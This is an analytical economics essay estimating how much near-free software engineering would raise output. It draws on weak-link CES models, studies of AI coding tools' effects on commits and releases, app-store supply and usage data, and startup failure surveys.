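Developers' total pay is the closest measure of what near-free engineering would save. As a rough illustration, two million developers who each cost their employer $200,000 a year would cost $400 billion, or about 1.3% of a $30 trillion economy. This estimate excludes designers, managers and developers' computers.

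A wider measure is the income businesses earn on all their information technology, including hardware. Jones and Tonetti estimate this at 3.0% of value added in the private business sector.

At σ = 0.5, with other tasks fixed, a share of 1.3% gives a gain of 1.3% and a share of 3% gives a gain of 3.1%. The choice of measure therefore changes the gain by a factor of two or three, while raising σ from 0.25 to 0.75 changes it by a factor of nine.

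### How easily does the economy substitute?

Nobody has measured σ between software and everything else in the economy. Jones and Tonetti instead rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. They cite a mean estimate of 0.3 from a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young.

Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds on the σ in their formula. When wages rise, firms cut back on tasks that need a lot of labor and give some tasks to machines. The estimated elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so σ should be lower. This is a good argument about capital and labor, but it doesn't establish that software is as hard to replace as the average task. Jones and Tonetti have also changed their baseline σ. It was 0.5 in the January slides and 0.3 in the March paper, and in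 July Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gave it as 0.2. At those values, the gain from unlimited software is 2%, 0.9% and 0.5%.

Computers offer more direct evidence. Their share of income in the private business sector rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, which is consistent with a σ below 1.

The small size of the fall also matters. Under the CES function, spending on computers relative to everything else is proportional to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. The drop from 4.3% to 3.0% means relative spending fell by 31%. That implies σ was about 0.66 if the relative price of computing fell threefold over that period, 0.84 if it fell tenfold, and 0.92 if it fell a hundredfold, all well above 0.3. At σ = 0.84, unlimited software would raise GDP by 11%, but ten times as much software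 would add less than 4%.

Jones and Tonetti can reply that computers also took over new tasks after 2000, such as selling books and giving directions. These tasks would have kept computers' share of income up and made σ look higher than it is for any fixed set of tasks. That is probably right, but then two elasticities matter. The low one describes what more software does for an economy that uses it as it does now, and the high one applies once an economy has had 20 years to find new uses and reorganise around them. If engineering became nearly free, its effect would follow the low elasticity at first and then move towards the high one.

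### Objections and replies

The 2% share comes from a time when programs were more expensive than they are now. This causes no error if σ is constant, because the formula already accounts for the share shrinking as software becomes abundant. Using a smaller share from a later year would leave out gains that had already occurred. The age of the estimate matters more if σ changes. In the late 1990s, computers' share of income rose even as they became cheaper, so for a few years businesses behaved as if σ were above 1. If software's share similarly rose steadily from 2% to 3% while its quantity grew tenfold, GDP would gain about 6%. If σ then settled at 0.5, unlimited software would add another 3%. The total of 9% is more than four times the original estimate, though it is still a static gain.

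Other critics doubt that σ will stay constant or matter. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models AI as a technology with fixed costs, such as training a model for a particular task. These costs give AI an advantage on tasks that a firm performs at large scale, and the elasticity between labor and AI depends on them. If near-free engineering lowered the fixed cost of adapting AI to each new task, AI could also replace people in jobs that are now too small to justify that cost.

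Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas improve all tasks generically in Jones and Tonetti's model, whereas inventors have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. Inventors had the same incentives throughout the last century, and Baumol's cost disease appeared anyway. Nursing and teaching take a growing share of spending because they are hard to improve, even though an inventor who succeeded would become very rich. AI might make these problems easier to solve. Coey concedes that proposing extensions to such models is much easier than building them.

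Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labor. It predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever tasks growth requires, but still expects weak links such as energy to limit growth. Distribution is partly such a limit, because even an AI sales team would have to compete for the same customers' attention.

A more serious problem is that the formula measures the value of having more of what software does now, while free software might do things it doesn't do today. Jones and Tonetti have a fixed list of tasks and treat inventions as new ways to do old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. They did this because, when tasks are complements, adding a new one can lower output by creating another weak link. They also tried a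 version in which new goods raise output by adding variety, but it complicated the model a great deal and led to many of the same predictions.

The formula can account for part of this objection. If software takes over bookkeeping, scheduling and telephone support, those tasks should count towards s. Suppose they make up another 8% of GDP. Then s is 10%, and the gain at σ = 0.5 with other tasks fixed is 11%. So the value of unlimited software lies between the 2% case and the one-third case, depending on how much of the work people do today can be done by software.

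This kind of expansion seems to have mattered a lot historically. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on a new task, US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth that additional workers and machines don't explain. The loss is at least 57% if σ is 0.1. For the publishing and software sector, with the set of tasks frozen in 1987, the loss is at least 50%. These figures depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", since they had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines were doing in each decade. But if they are even roughly right, the 2% estimate leaves out the main way machines have raised output.

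According to the same data, however, businesses automated only about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation also never raised long-run growth above its usual 2%. According to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's essay, that held through electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet, all of which brought new products. Growth might have slowed without them, in which case each was worth a great deal. Either way, the record gives little reason to expect a sudden jump in growth when one more technology becomes cheap.

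Coey also notes that people and AI often work on the same task together, while in Jones and Tonetti's model either a machine or a person does each task. A nurse with better scheduling software can see more patients, and an engineer with better simulation tools can design a better pump. In the formula, such effects raise B, and a 1% rise in B raises GDP by 1% whatever σ is. If unlimited software made the rest of the economy 2% more productive, that would add as much to GDP as the software's direct effect at σ = 0.5.

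## From written code to software that people use

Weak-link models imply that a gain in one kind of work produces a smaller gain in final output. Software is a good test, because developers leave a dated record of nearly every step of their work, and app stores show how many people use the result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers. (Mert Demirer also co-wrote the study of AI chains.) With the latest AI tools, the developers saved 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more finished versions.

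### Measuring AI's effect at each stage

The developers in the study use GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They write lines of code in files and bundle related changes into a commit, a saved step they can undo. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect the commits and merge them into the shared version. Each project has its own repository. From time to time its owners package the code as a release, a numbered version other people can install.

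Demirer and colleagues compare three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched with Copilot in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which arrived in early 2025, edit files and run programs while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which arrived in May 2025, work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a developer who had also opened a pull request, exactly one year before the adoption date, and had been similarly active in the weeks before that pull request. They went back a year because many developers who now seem not to use AI may use it privately, which would make the tools look less effective. Those who do avoid AI may also be less productive for other reasons, which would make the tools look more effective. For each pair, the researchers tracked weekly output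 for 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each person's earlier average. Their preferred estimates come from weeks 21–30, after the first burst of experimentation.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
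| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 |

The last column adds the three gains, although the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted in 2025. If the gains multiplied instead, commits would rise to 3.8 times the old level, but releases would still be at 1.3 times. Autonomous agents have no release figure because they can't publish releases themselves.

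Developers chose when to adopt, so the gains might reflect busy periods that would have happened anyway. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, had a short burst of activity but no lasting gain in commits. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, kept a gain of about 23%, some of which may be a real effect of the tool. Even if all of it were bias, most of the 109% gain from interactive agents would remain. The autocomplete result can also be compared with randomised trials. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) gave an autocomplete tool to a random subset of 4,867 developers at three companies and found that they completed 26% more tasks. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the two estimates are compatible.

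The figures for releases are less reliable than those for commits because only a minority of the developers had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and the study had to drop the rest. The rise in releases also varied by tool, from 29% among people who adopted Claude Code to about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

Counting lines of code and releases may exaggerate how much the gains from AI shrink between the two. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the line count, and a team that does twice as much work may put more into each release instead of releasing twice as often. Longer code can't explain why releases rise less than commits, though, and Demirer and colleagues find the same pattern among developers at every level of activity.

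GitHub-wide totals show the same trend. By early 2026, Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of commits to public repositories. Merged pull requests and new repositories grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, and growth in both accelerated in early 2025, more so for pull requests.

### A layered model of production

The researchers explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions. At each stage after the first, output combines what arrives from the stage before with the effort that people or AI put in at this stage. Commits, for example, combine changed files with the work of organising them. If the amount arriving from the previous stage grows by a factor A and effort at this stage stays the same, output at this stage grows by the factor

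[ θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ) ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This is the CES function from the dental example, with the upstream weight θ in place of the cost share. When the previous stage delivers 1% more, this stage's output rises by θ%.

If the dental company's agents deliver ten times as much code to the next stage, where σ is 0.25 and θ is 0.5, then ρ is −3 and 10 to the power −3 is 0.001. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.5005, which gives 1.26 when raised to the power −1/3. Unlimited code makes the first term zero, and the result is still 1.26 to two decimal places. Doubling the code gives 1.21, so the first doubling provides four-fifths of the gain that extra code can add at this stage. With unlimited code, the result would be 2 if σ were 0.5, and 8 if it were 0.75.

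Demirer and colleagues estimated σ and θ from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete directly helps only with writing lines. They took the 228% rise in lines as given, applied the formula five times in a row, and found that σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75 best matched the gains at the later stages. The table compares the measured gains with the formula's results at these values, and also shows what would happen if the amount of code were unlimited.

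| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain in the fitted model | Gain in the fitted model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In this model, autocomplete already provides almost all the gain in releases that extra code can produce. Interactive agents write far more code, but the fitted model predicts the same 9% gain for them. The measured gain was 20%, so agents must also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

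The stage at which AI enters the chain therefore matters more than how much it produces there. If AI could deliver unlimited finished pull requests, only two stages would remain and, under the formula, releases could rise by at most 32%. If it could deliver unlimited working projects, one stage would remain and the limit would be 59%. The 30% increase that Demirer and colleagues measured for all tools together is already close to the 32% limit. If the fitted values are right, large further gains would have to come from the last two stages.

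These estimates may not be right. The fit uses two parameters to match five numbers, and it assumes that σ and θ are the same at every stage, which Demirer and colleagues call highly stylised. The formula also holds people's effort at the later stages constant. A developer who saves two hours of typing can spend them on reviewing, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, and if more developers learn to do that, the ceilings will rise. The value of 0.25 is close to the σ that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, but as far as anyone knows this is a coincidence. Their σ describes substitution between thousands of different tasks, while this one describes substitution between code and the work of releasing it.

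### What people still do

If the later stages limit output, the nature of the work there matters. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI compresses only the middle layer. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at how engineers describe the parts of their work that resist automation and found three: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and answering for it, and maintaining the understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings that both of these require.

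For the dental company, specifying means deciding what should happen when a patient cancels an hour before an appointment, and finding out whether every clinic wants the same rule. Reviewing means checking that the new cancellation feature does this and hasn't broken the reminders. Integrating means making it work with the billing change another team made that week. Answering for the result means that when a clinic loses a day of bookings, someone at the company has to explain why, fix it and perhaps pay compensation.

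Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post on the essay, reports that AI already helps with deciding and verifying too, and that what remains is a deep understanding of the problem and of what the agents are building. This help is the most likely reason for the gains that Demirer and colleagues found at the later stages. Accountability is harder to hand over to AI. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that if machines can't be accountable, people have to understand what machines produce, however much of it there is.

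Bain measured writing and testing code at 25–35% of the development lifecycle. According to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, the rest of a developer's time goes to reviewing code, understanding requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation.

When code arrives faster than people can review it, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose a team can review 20 pull requests a day and used to receive 18. If agents raise the number received to 30, the queue grows by 10 every working day, and after six weeks 300 pull requests are waiting, which is 15 days of reviewing. By then some no longer fit the code they were meant to change. In February 2026 the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests, according to *The Final Bottleneck*. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone who isn't a trusted contributor.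 This keeps the queue short but discards some of the extra engineering.

There are similar signs in company data. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically, analysed 28 million of its customers' runs. An O'Reilly article reports that the number of runs rose 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch, the shared version from which it ships, fell 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

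The 7% fall and the 30% rise in releases can both be correct because the two studies measure different things. CircleCI reports the median team, whether or not it uses AI heavily, while Demirer and colleagues average the percentage gains of people who adopted AI, which were largest among the least active developers. A few teams speeding up a great deal can raise the average without raising the median. The CircleCI data also have no comparison group, so they can't show that AI caused the fall.

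Timed experiments measure how long a developer needs to finish a task, so they include some of the time spent checking code. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. O'Reilly reports that in METR's follow-up later that year, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included zero. The true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Taken at face value, an 18% cut in time means 22% more tasks per hour, which is much closer to the measured gain in releases than to the gain in lines of code.

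Anthropic reported in late 2025 that pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67%. O'Reilly quotes Fiona Fung, who directs engineering on Claude Code, as saying that verification, code review and security now slow her team down more than writing code does. Anthropic also found that 27% of its AI-assisted work would not have been done without AI. Some of that work is valuable and some is work nobody had thought worth doing, but all of it needs review.

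The middle stages are also where AI is improving fastest. Among the first adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits was stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. The bottleneck will probably keep moving towards the end of the chain, which for most software comes after release.

### More apps, no more use

To see whether the extra software found users, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from 2020 to May 2026 on four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play for Android phones, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They counted the new apps each month and, except on SourceForge, added up their use over their first three months. They measured use by downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, and by the number of ratings on the App Store, because Apple doesn't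 publish download counts. They left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled on phones.

| Marketplace | New apps per month before | New apps per month in spring or mid-2026 | Use of new apps in their first three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | roughly flat |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | about 60,000 | roughly flat |
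| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as it was before |
| SourceForge | – | no acceleration | no data |

The share of new apps that hardly anyone uses also went up. In early 2025, 79% of new iPhone apps got fewer than ten ratings within three months, and by the end of the year 86% did. On Chrome, the share of extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

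According to Sensor Tower data in *The Vibe Coding Effect* (Tilley, 2026), the number of new apps per year on the App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of new apps was 84% higher than a year earlier. Sensor Tower counted almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year before, and TechSpot (2026) expects the full year to beat the 2016 record of 890,000. Launches on the two main stores together were up 104% in April, according to data from the rival analytics firm Appfigures reported by Digital Today (2026).

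App downloads barely grew. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, puts the rise in App Store downloads at 2% for the first half of the year. Worldwide downloads across app stores were stable in the second quarter, at 36.8 billion, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Global mobile IAP revenue reached $43.6bn, up 5.3% year-on-year* (2026). In the third quarter they rose by 0.1% to 37.6 billion, while in-app spending rose by 4.4% to $45 billion, according to 吳's report for a Taiwanese news site, *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (2026).

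Much of the growth in spending went to AI companies. Revenue from generative AI apps rose by 103% in the third quarter, and ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the app with the highest revenue in the world. So consumers paid more for AI, but mostly for assistants from a few well-known companies.

These totals are estimates, and MacStories' *App Store Chaos* points out that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data. Revenue is the least reliable, because customers can increasingly pay outside the store. US spending on the App Store fell by 6% in the second quarter of 2026, the first fall in the decade that Sensor Tower has tracked it. Sensor Tower attributes the fall largely to a court case that forced Apple to let developers send customers elsewhere to pay, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple reportedly saw US App Store spending fall for the first time* (2026). The figures also exclude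 most of the commerce that runs through apps. Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026) puts 2025 sales of physical goods and services, such as groceries and travel, at $1.1 trillion, and sales of digital ones at $149 billion.

Apple's longer series shows that sales depend only loosely on the number of new apps. Sales through App Store apps nearly tripled between 2019 and 2025, even though developers launched far fewer apps in most of those years than in 2016. Existing apps improved and more people shopped on their phones, neither of which required a larger catalogue.

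### Distribution as a scarce input

Distribution limits output because it depends on people's limited attention. The average user spent 3.6 hours a day in apps in 2025, 1.1% more than in 2024, according to GameDev Reports' *Sensor Tower* (2026). That user opened about ten apps a day and 34 a month. The monthly number rose by 5.4%, or fewer than two apps, while developers added nearly 600,000 apps to the App Store that year.

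If the number of new apps doubles while total downloads grow by 2%, and new apps keep the same share of downloads, the average new app gets about half as many downloads as before. A developer can build an app in a weekend and still need years to persuade people to use it regularly, because they have to give up time they spend on something else.

App stores also control which apps reach users. Apple told reporters that it had been reviewing more than 200,000 submissions a week, that a person looks at every one, and that the average review takes 1.5 days, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (2026). Developers have complained of longer delays, which Apple denies. By Apple's figures, review is keeping up, with help from AI tools. But passing review only gets an app into the catalogue, and Apple also controls how high it ranks in search results.

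Businesses can buy attention through advertising and sales staff, but the price depends on how many others want it. Suppose a new clinic is worth $5,000 to the dental company after support costs, a sales visit costs $200, and one visit in ten succeeds. Winning a clinic then costs $2,000, which leaves $3,000 for engineering. A rival with the same $600,000 engineering bill must win 200 clinics a year to break even, which keeps most would-be rivals out.

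When engineering costs almost nothing, a rival can survive on a handful of clinics, so many more firms enter and visit the same clinics. Owners who used to hear from three vendors a year now hear from ten, and listen to each one less. If only one visit in 25 succeeds, winning a clinic costs $5,000 and nothing is left over. The industry's engineering savings have then gone to sales visits, and dentists have no more software than before. Firms might instead pass the savings to clinics by cutting prices, or to an equipment supplier or search engine by paying for access to clinics. In each case the firm that automated its engineering keeps little of the savings.

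*Mobile gaming revenue stalls at $82B as downloads decline in 2025* (Mobile Marketing Reads, 2026) describes a maturing mobile market in which companies find it harder to acquire users and rely more on earning money from those they already have. Advertising is concentrated among a few sellers. In the third quarter of 2026, social networks took 55.8% of the US digital advertising spending that Sensor Tower tracks, mostly through Facebook and Instagram. ChatGPT took nearly 0.5%, up from less than 0.2% a quarter earlier, and software companies already account for 17% of its advertising. If people start asking assistants which software to use, the assistants' owners will control a large part of distribution.

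### Poor apps or slow discovery

The flat usage figures have two possible explanations. The additional apps may not be worth using, or people may not be finding the good ones. Demirer and colleagues write that they can't tell from their data which is right. The answer matters because better coding agents could fix bad apps, but no amount of engineering would give people more time to discover good ones.

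For many of the new apps, the first explanation makes more economic sense. If an app used to cost $20,000 to build and now costs $500, most apps that exist only because of AI are ones whose makers expected to earn between those amounts. Somebody would probably have built the more promising ideas already. There are exceptions, such as a nurse with an excellent idea and no money for a programmer, but they would have to be common to change the total. Reports about the new apps also fit this explanation. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience, and describes clones of established apps, apps that mishandle private data and apps that don't work.

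MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports that the site's editors have received a flood of app pitches since late 2025 with no marked drop in quality, and that experienced developers are releasing and updating apps faster. Developers who pitch to a specialist website are more serious than the average newcomer, so this is a selected sample. The pitches still show that the surge in new apps includes competent work, and if some of that work goes unused, part of the problem is that users don't find it.

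Sensor Tower's figures imply about 43,000 new iPhone apps a month in early 2025 and 79,000 a year later. If 21% of the first group and 14% of the second collected ten ratings, the number of apps with at least a small audience rose from about 9,000 a month to 11,000, a gain of 23% from an 84% rise in supply. About one in 18 of the additional apps found an audience, compared with one in five before. The calculation is rough because it mixes two sources, but it suggests that publishing more apps increases the number that get noticed by much less than it increases supply.

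Demirer and colleagues may go too far when they conclude from the rising share of unnoticed apps that consumers aren't benefiting from better matches. A left-handed guitarist who switches from a general tuning app to one for left-handed players is better off, even though total use doesn't rise. The number of successful apps can grow while the share of failures rises, and each success may be a better match for a few thousand people. The gain is probably small, since those people were already using something similar, but the data don't exclude it.

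The timing of the data also leaves open the possibility that users are slow to discover new apps. The stores' biggest increase in new apps came in 2026, and a three-month window on data that end in May covers little of it. New businesses usually revise a product several times before it catches on. A month's total usage also depends on a few hits, so one more could change the result. However, Demirer and colleagues got the same result with other windows, and discovery would have to be very slow to explain why worldwide downloads were still flat in the third quarter of 2026, a year and a half after agents became widely available.

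All these figures cover only part of the software industry. The developer data come from public repositories. A check against GitHub's internal records showed that they include only 24% of the people who use its autonomous agent, but 73% of what those people do with it. The marketplace data leave out websites, programs that businesses sell directly to other businesses, and programs that companies write for their own staff. They also count only new apps, so improvements to existing apps don't register as new supply. Somebody who uses an agent to build a personal budget tracker and never publishes it doesn't appear at all, and may even reduce the count by not downloading someone else's.

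The gap matters most for internal software, because it is easy to distribute. A bank that writes a better program for its loan officers can tell them to use it, and doesn't have to compete with a million other apps for attention. But it still needs people to specify the program, check it and train the staff, so the stages before release limit output there too. The dental company falls between the bank and the App Store. It sells to a few thousand clinics that it could list by name, but it must persuade them one at a time.

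## What startup failures show about scarce inputs

App-store data show that most new apps find hardly any users, but not why. Failed startups offer better evidence, because many founders publish post-mortems, or accounts of what went wrong. Founders are far more likely to write that too few people wanted the product or that the money ran out than that they couldn't finish the product or that it didn't work. Those last two reasons should be common rather than rare if engineering were the scarcest input.

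### What founders and investors blame

The largest recent analysis is CB Insights' *The top 9 reasons startups fail* (2026). CB Insights, which sells data on private companies, collected post-mortems, interviews and shutdown announcements for 431 venture-backed startups that had closed since 2023. Of the 385 for which it identified reasons, 70% ran out of capital and 43% had poor product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted the product enough to pay for it. Bad timing or a weak economy hurt 29%, and 19% had unsustainable unit economics, meaning a typical customer cost more than they brought in. The shares add up to more than 100% because many startups had several problems. According to Swipefile's *Why Startups Fail Chart* (2026), the other reasons on the CB Insights list, which are strategy, rivals, leadership, technology and legal trouble, each account for less than 6%.

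CB Insights had done similar work on smaller samples. In 2014 it read 101 post-mortems, and 42% of them cited a lack of market need, according to Fortune's *Why startups fail according to their founders* (2014). *The Top 20 Reasons Startups Fail* (CB Insights, 2020), also based on 101 post-mortems, ranks user-unfriendly products sixth and poor marketing eighth. For *The Top 12 Reasons Startups Fail* (2021), CB Insights read 111 newer post-mortems. Lack of cash came first, at 38%, and lack of market need second, at 35%, according to SmartCompany's *Startup founders give 12 reasons they think ventures fail*.

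Other researchers asked founders directly. For *Why Startups Fail* (2026), Wilbur Labs, a company that creates startups, surveyed 200 US technology founders in February 2026 about why their company had failed or had to pivot (switch to a different product or business model). The website Failory interviewed the founders of more than 80 failed startups, and marketing problems accounted for 56% of the failures, according to mayhem's *Why Most Startups Fail*. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork when a company shuts down, records the reasons its customers give and published the latest ones in *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026).

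Investors explain startup failures differently. Gompers, Gornall and Kaplan surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and asked for the single most important factor in their failed investments. Of the 511 who answered that question, 55% chose the team.

| Evidence, newest first | No demand | Money | Competition | Marketing | Team | Product or technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleClosure, customers closing in early 2026 | – | 28% | – | – | 5% | – |
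| CB Insights 2026, 385 startups | 43% | 70% | under 6% | – | under 6% | under 6% |
| Wilbur Labs 2026, 200 founders | – | 25% | 45% | – | 30% | 44% |
| CB Insights 2021, 111 startups | 35% | 38% | 20% | – | 14% | 8% |
| Gompers and colleagues 2020, 511 investors | 3% | – | – | – | 55% | 8% |
| CB Insights 2014 (from Fortune), 101 startups | 42% | 29% | 19% | – | 23% | – |
| Failory (from mayhem), 80+ startups, undated | – | 16% | – | 56% | 18% | 6% |

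Some of these categories are broader than their names. Wilbur Labs counts market shifts as competition, and Failory's marketing figure probably includes lack of demand. DesignRush's *Startup Failure Rates* has the same shares as Failory for team, money and technology, but its marketing share is 22%, which is 34 points lower. That gap would fit a separate category for products nobody wanted.

The share of failures attributed to money ranges from 16% to 70%, mainly because almost every failed startup ends by running out of cash. CB Insights calls this the final cause of failure rather than the root problem, and Smart Bear's *Avoid blundering* treats it as a consequence of failure unless the founders overspent. Most startups in the 2026 sample could afford to build something, since the median one had raised $11 million, enough to pay ten engineers $200,000 a year for more than five years.

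SimpleClosure's lower figure for money may also be misleading. Its customers were almost as likely to cite a personal decision or a change of priorities (22%) as a lack of money, and the company concludes that choosing to close is now as common as running out of cash. But the median customer outside AI had $13,000 left in the bank, which wouldn't pay one engineer for a month. Many of the founders who cited changed priorities probably knew they were nearly out of money.

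People also explain failure in ways that suit them. Tom Eisenmann, a Harvard Business School professor who studies startup failure, says that founders blame circumstances and investors blame founders, according to Startup Savant's *Harvard's Tom Eisenmann Reveals the Real Reasons Startups Fail*. The table fits this, as investors were nearly four times as likely to name the team as founders were in the 2021 post-mortems. The low figures for technology are more believable because the two groups have opposite biases and neither often blames it. Investors do blame technology where it is the hard part. In Gompers and colleagues' survey, 36% of healthcare investors named it as the main factor in their failures, against 3% of information technology investors.

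Comparing companies that did well with companies that did badly is one way around the excuses people give for failure. Eisenmann (2020), in *Determinants of early-stage startup performance*, surveyed 470 founders and chief executives whose companies had raised between $500,000 and $3 million in a first round, and asked whether their shares had since gained or lost value. The founder's age, education and personality predicted almost nothing. Companies did better if they quickly tested whether their business model worked, a practice known as "lean startup". Gompers, quoted in Institutional Investor's *The Problematic VC Threatening Study That Has Split Harvard Professors*, objects that the sample was limited and perhaps skewed towards successful founders, and that decades of data on tens of thousands of companies show that some founder traits do matter. Eisenmann agrees that the respondents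 were probably too optimistic. The result on early testing is still a useful hint that demand insight separates good startups from bad ones, though founders of successful companies may remember being more methodical than they were.

Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Why Early-Stage Software Startups Fail* (2017) examines two failed software companies through their chief executives and finds that neither had a consistent way of understanding the problem it wanted to solve. The Startup Genome project compared startups that skipped stages of development with ones that didn't. According to mayhem, those that skipped stages wrote 3.4 times as much code while they were still looking for a problem worth solving. The extra code didn't rescue them, though it may have been a result of not knowing what customers wanted rather than a cause of their trouble.

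### How many failures were engineering failures?

Counting only the failures where somebody names technology as the cause gives a low estimate of 3–6%. The share is 3% among investors in information technology, 6% among Failory's founders and under 6% in the 2026 CB Insights sample.

A high estimate comes from the Wilbur Labs survey, in which 44% of founders blamed technology or product issues. That figure overstates how often engineering problems cause startups to fail. The question covered pivots as well as failures, and 81% of the founders had pivoted at least once, so many of the answers describe companies that survived. "Product issues" can also mean a working program that customers don't like. Half of the founders named technological disruption, including AI, as the top threat to their company, which suggests that some of them had a rival's technology in mind.

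The 2021 CB Insights figures fall between these readings. Poor product accounts for 8% of failures and the wrong team for 14%, so at most 22% involved one or the other. Some of the team problems were engineering problems. A few founders wished they had started with a chief technology officer, and Fieldbook, which made a database product, couldn't hire the engineers it needed. Other team problems had nothing to do with engineering, such as the death of Stratolaunch's founder, Paul Allen.

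Even the category of poor products contains at least one case of weak demand. Shoes of Prey let shoppers design their own shoes and learned that most of them would rather copy what celebrities wear. CB Insights also files some engineering problems under other headings. It lists Inboard, a skateboard company, as a pivot gone bad, but Inboard closed because it ran out of money before it finished developing its electric scooter. The self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics blamed bad timing, by which its founder meant that investors lost interest when the expected breakthroughs in AI failed to arrive.

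The share of startup failures attributed to a given cause depends heavily on how causes are labeled. The website Loot Drop used AI to help sort the causes of more than 900 failures and found product problems in 86% of them, competition in 83% and a lack of market need in only 36%. Its ten categories add up to 534%, or more than five causes per company. If each cause were independent and fatal, fewer than one startup in a thousand would survive, so most of these must be ordinary problems that successful companies also have. Rich Mironov, who advises companies on product management, suspects a bias toward blaming the product. He writes in *10x Coding Speed Won't 10x Revenue* (2026) that "the code was late" is almost always an excuse, and that most products fail because they don't reach enough people with a painful enough problem.

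For software startups, 10–20% seems the most reasonable guess. That is well above the share founders and investors admit to, which allows for cases classified under other causes, and well below the 44%.

### Success as a product of four steps

A share of failures is not the same as the gain from fixing them, because a company with bad engineering may have other fatal problems. Suppose that a startup succeeds only if it builds a working product, people want that product, the company reaches them, and its money lasts long enough. This is the O-ring model with probabilities in place of qualities. With illustrative odds of 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of success is

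0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

| Step | Odds | Share of failures that stop at this step | Success rate if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 0.8 | 22% | 12.0% |
| Wanted | 0.4 | 53% | 24.0% |
| Distributed | 0.5 | 18% | 19.2% |
| Funded long enough | 0.6 | 7% | 16.0% |

Out of 1,000 startups, 200 never produce a working product. Perfect engineering would give all 200 a working product, but only 24 of them would also have the customers, distribution and money they need. The other 176 would still fail because they lacked at least one of these. Successes would rise from 96 to 120, or from 9.6% to 12%. Vreal is a real example of a company that failed after building its product. It delivered the virtual-reality space it had promised for video-game streamers, but hardly anyone used it.

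Better demand insight would do more. If founders learned enough about customers to raise the probability of building something people want from 0.4 to 0.5, success would rise as much as it would with perfect engineering, and at 0.6 it would reach 14.4%. The two improvements also reinforce each other, since perfect engineering adds 36 successes per thousand startups when that probability is 0.6, compared with 24 when it is 0.4.

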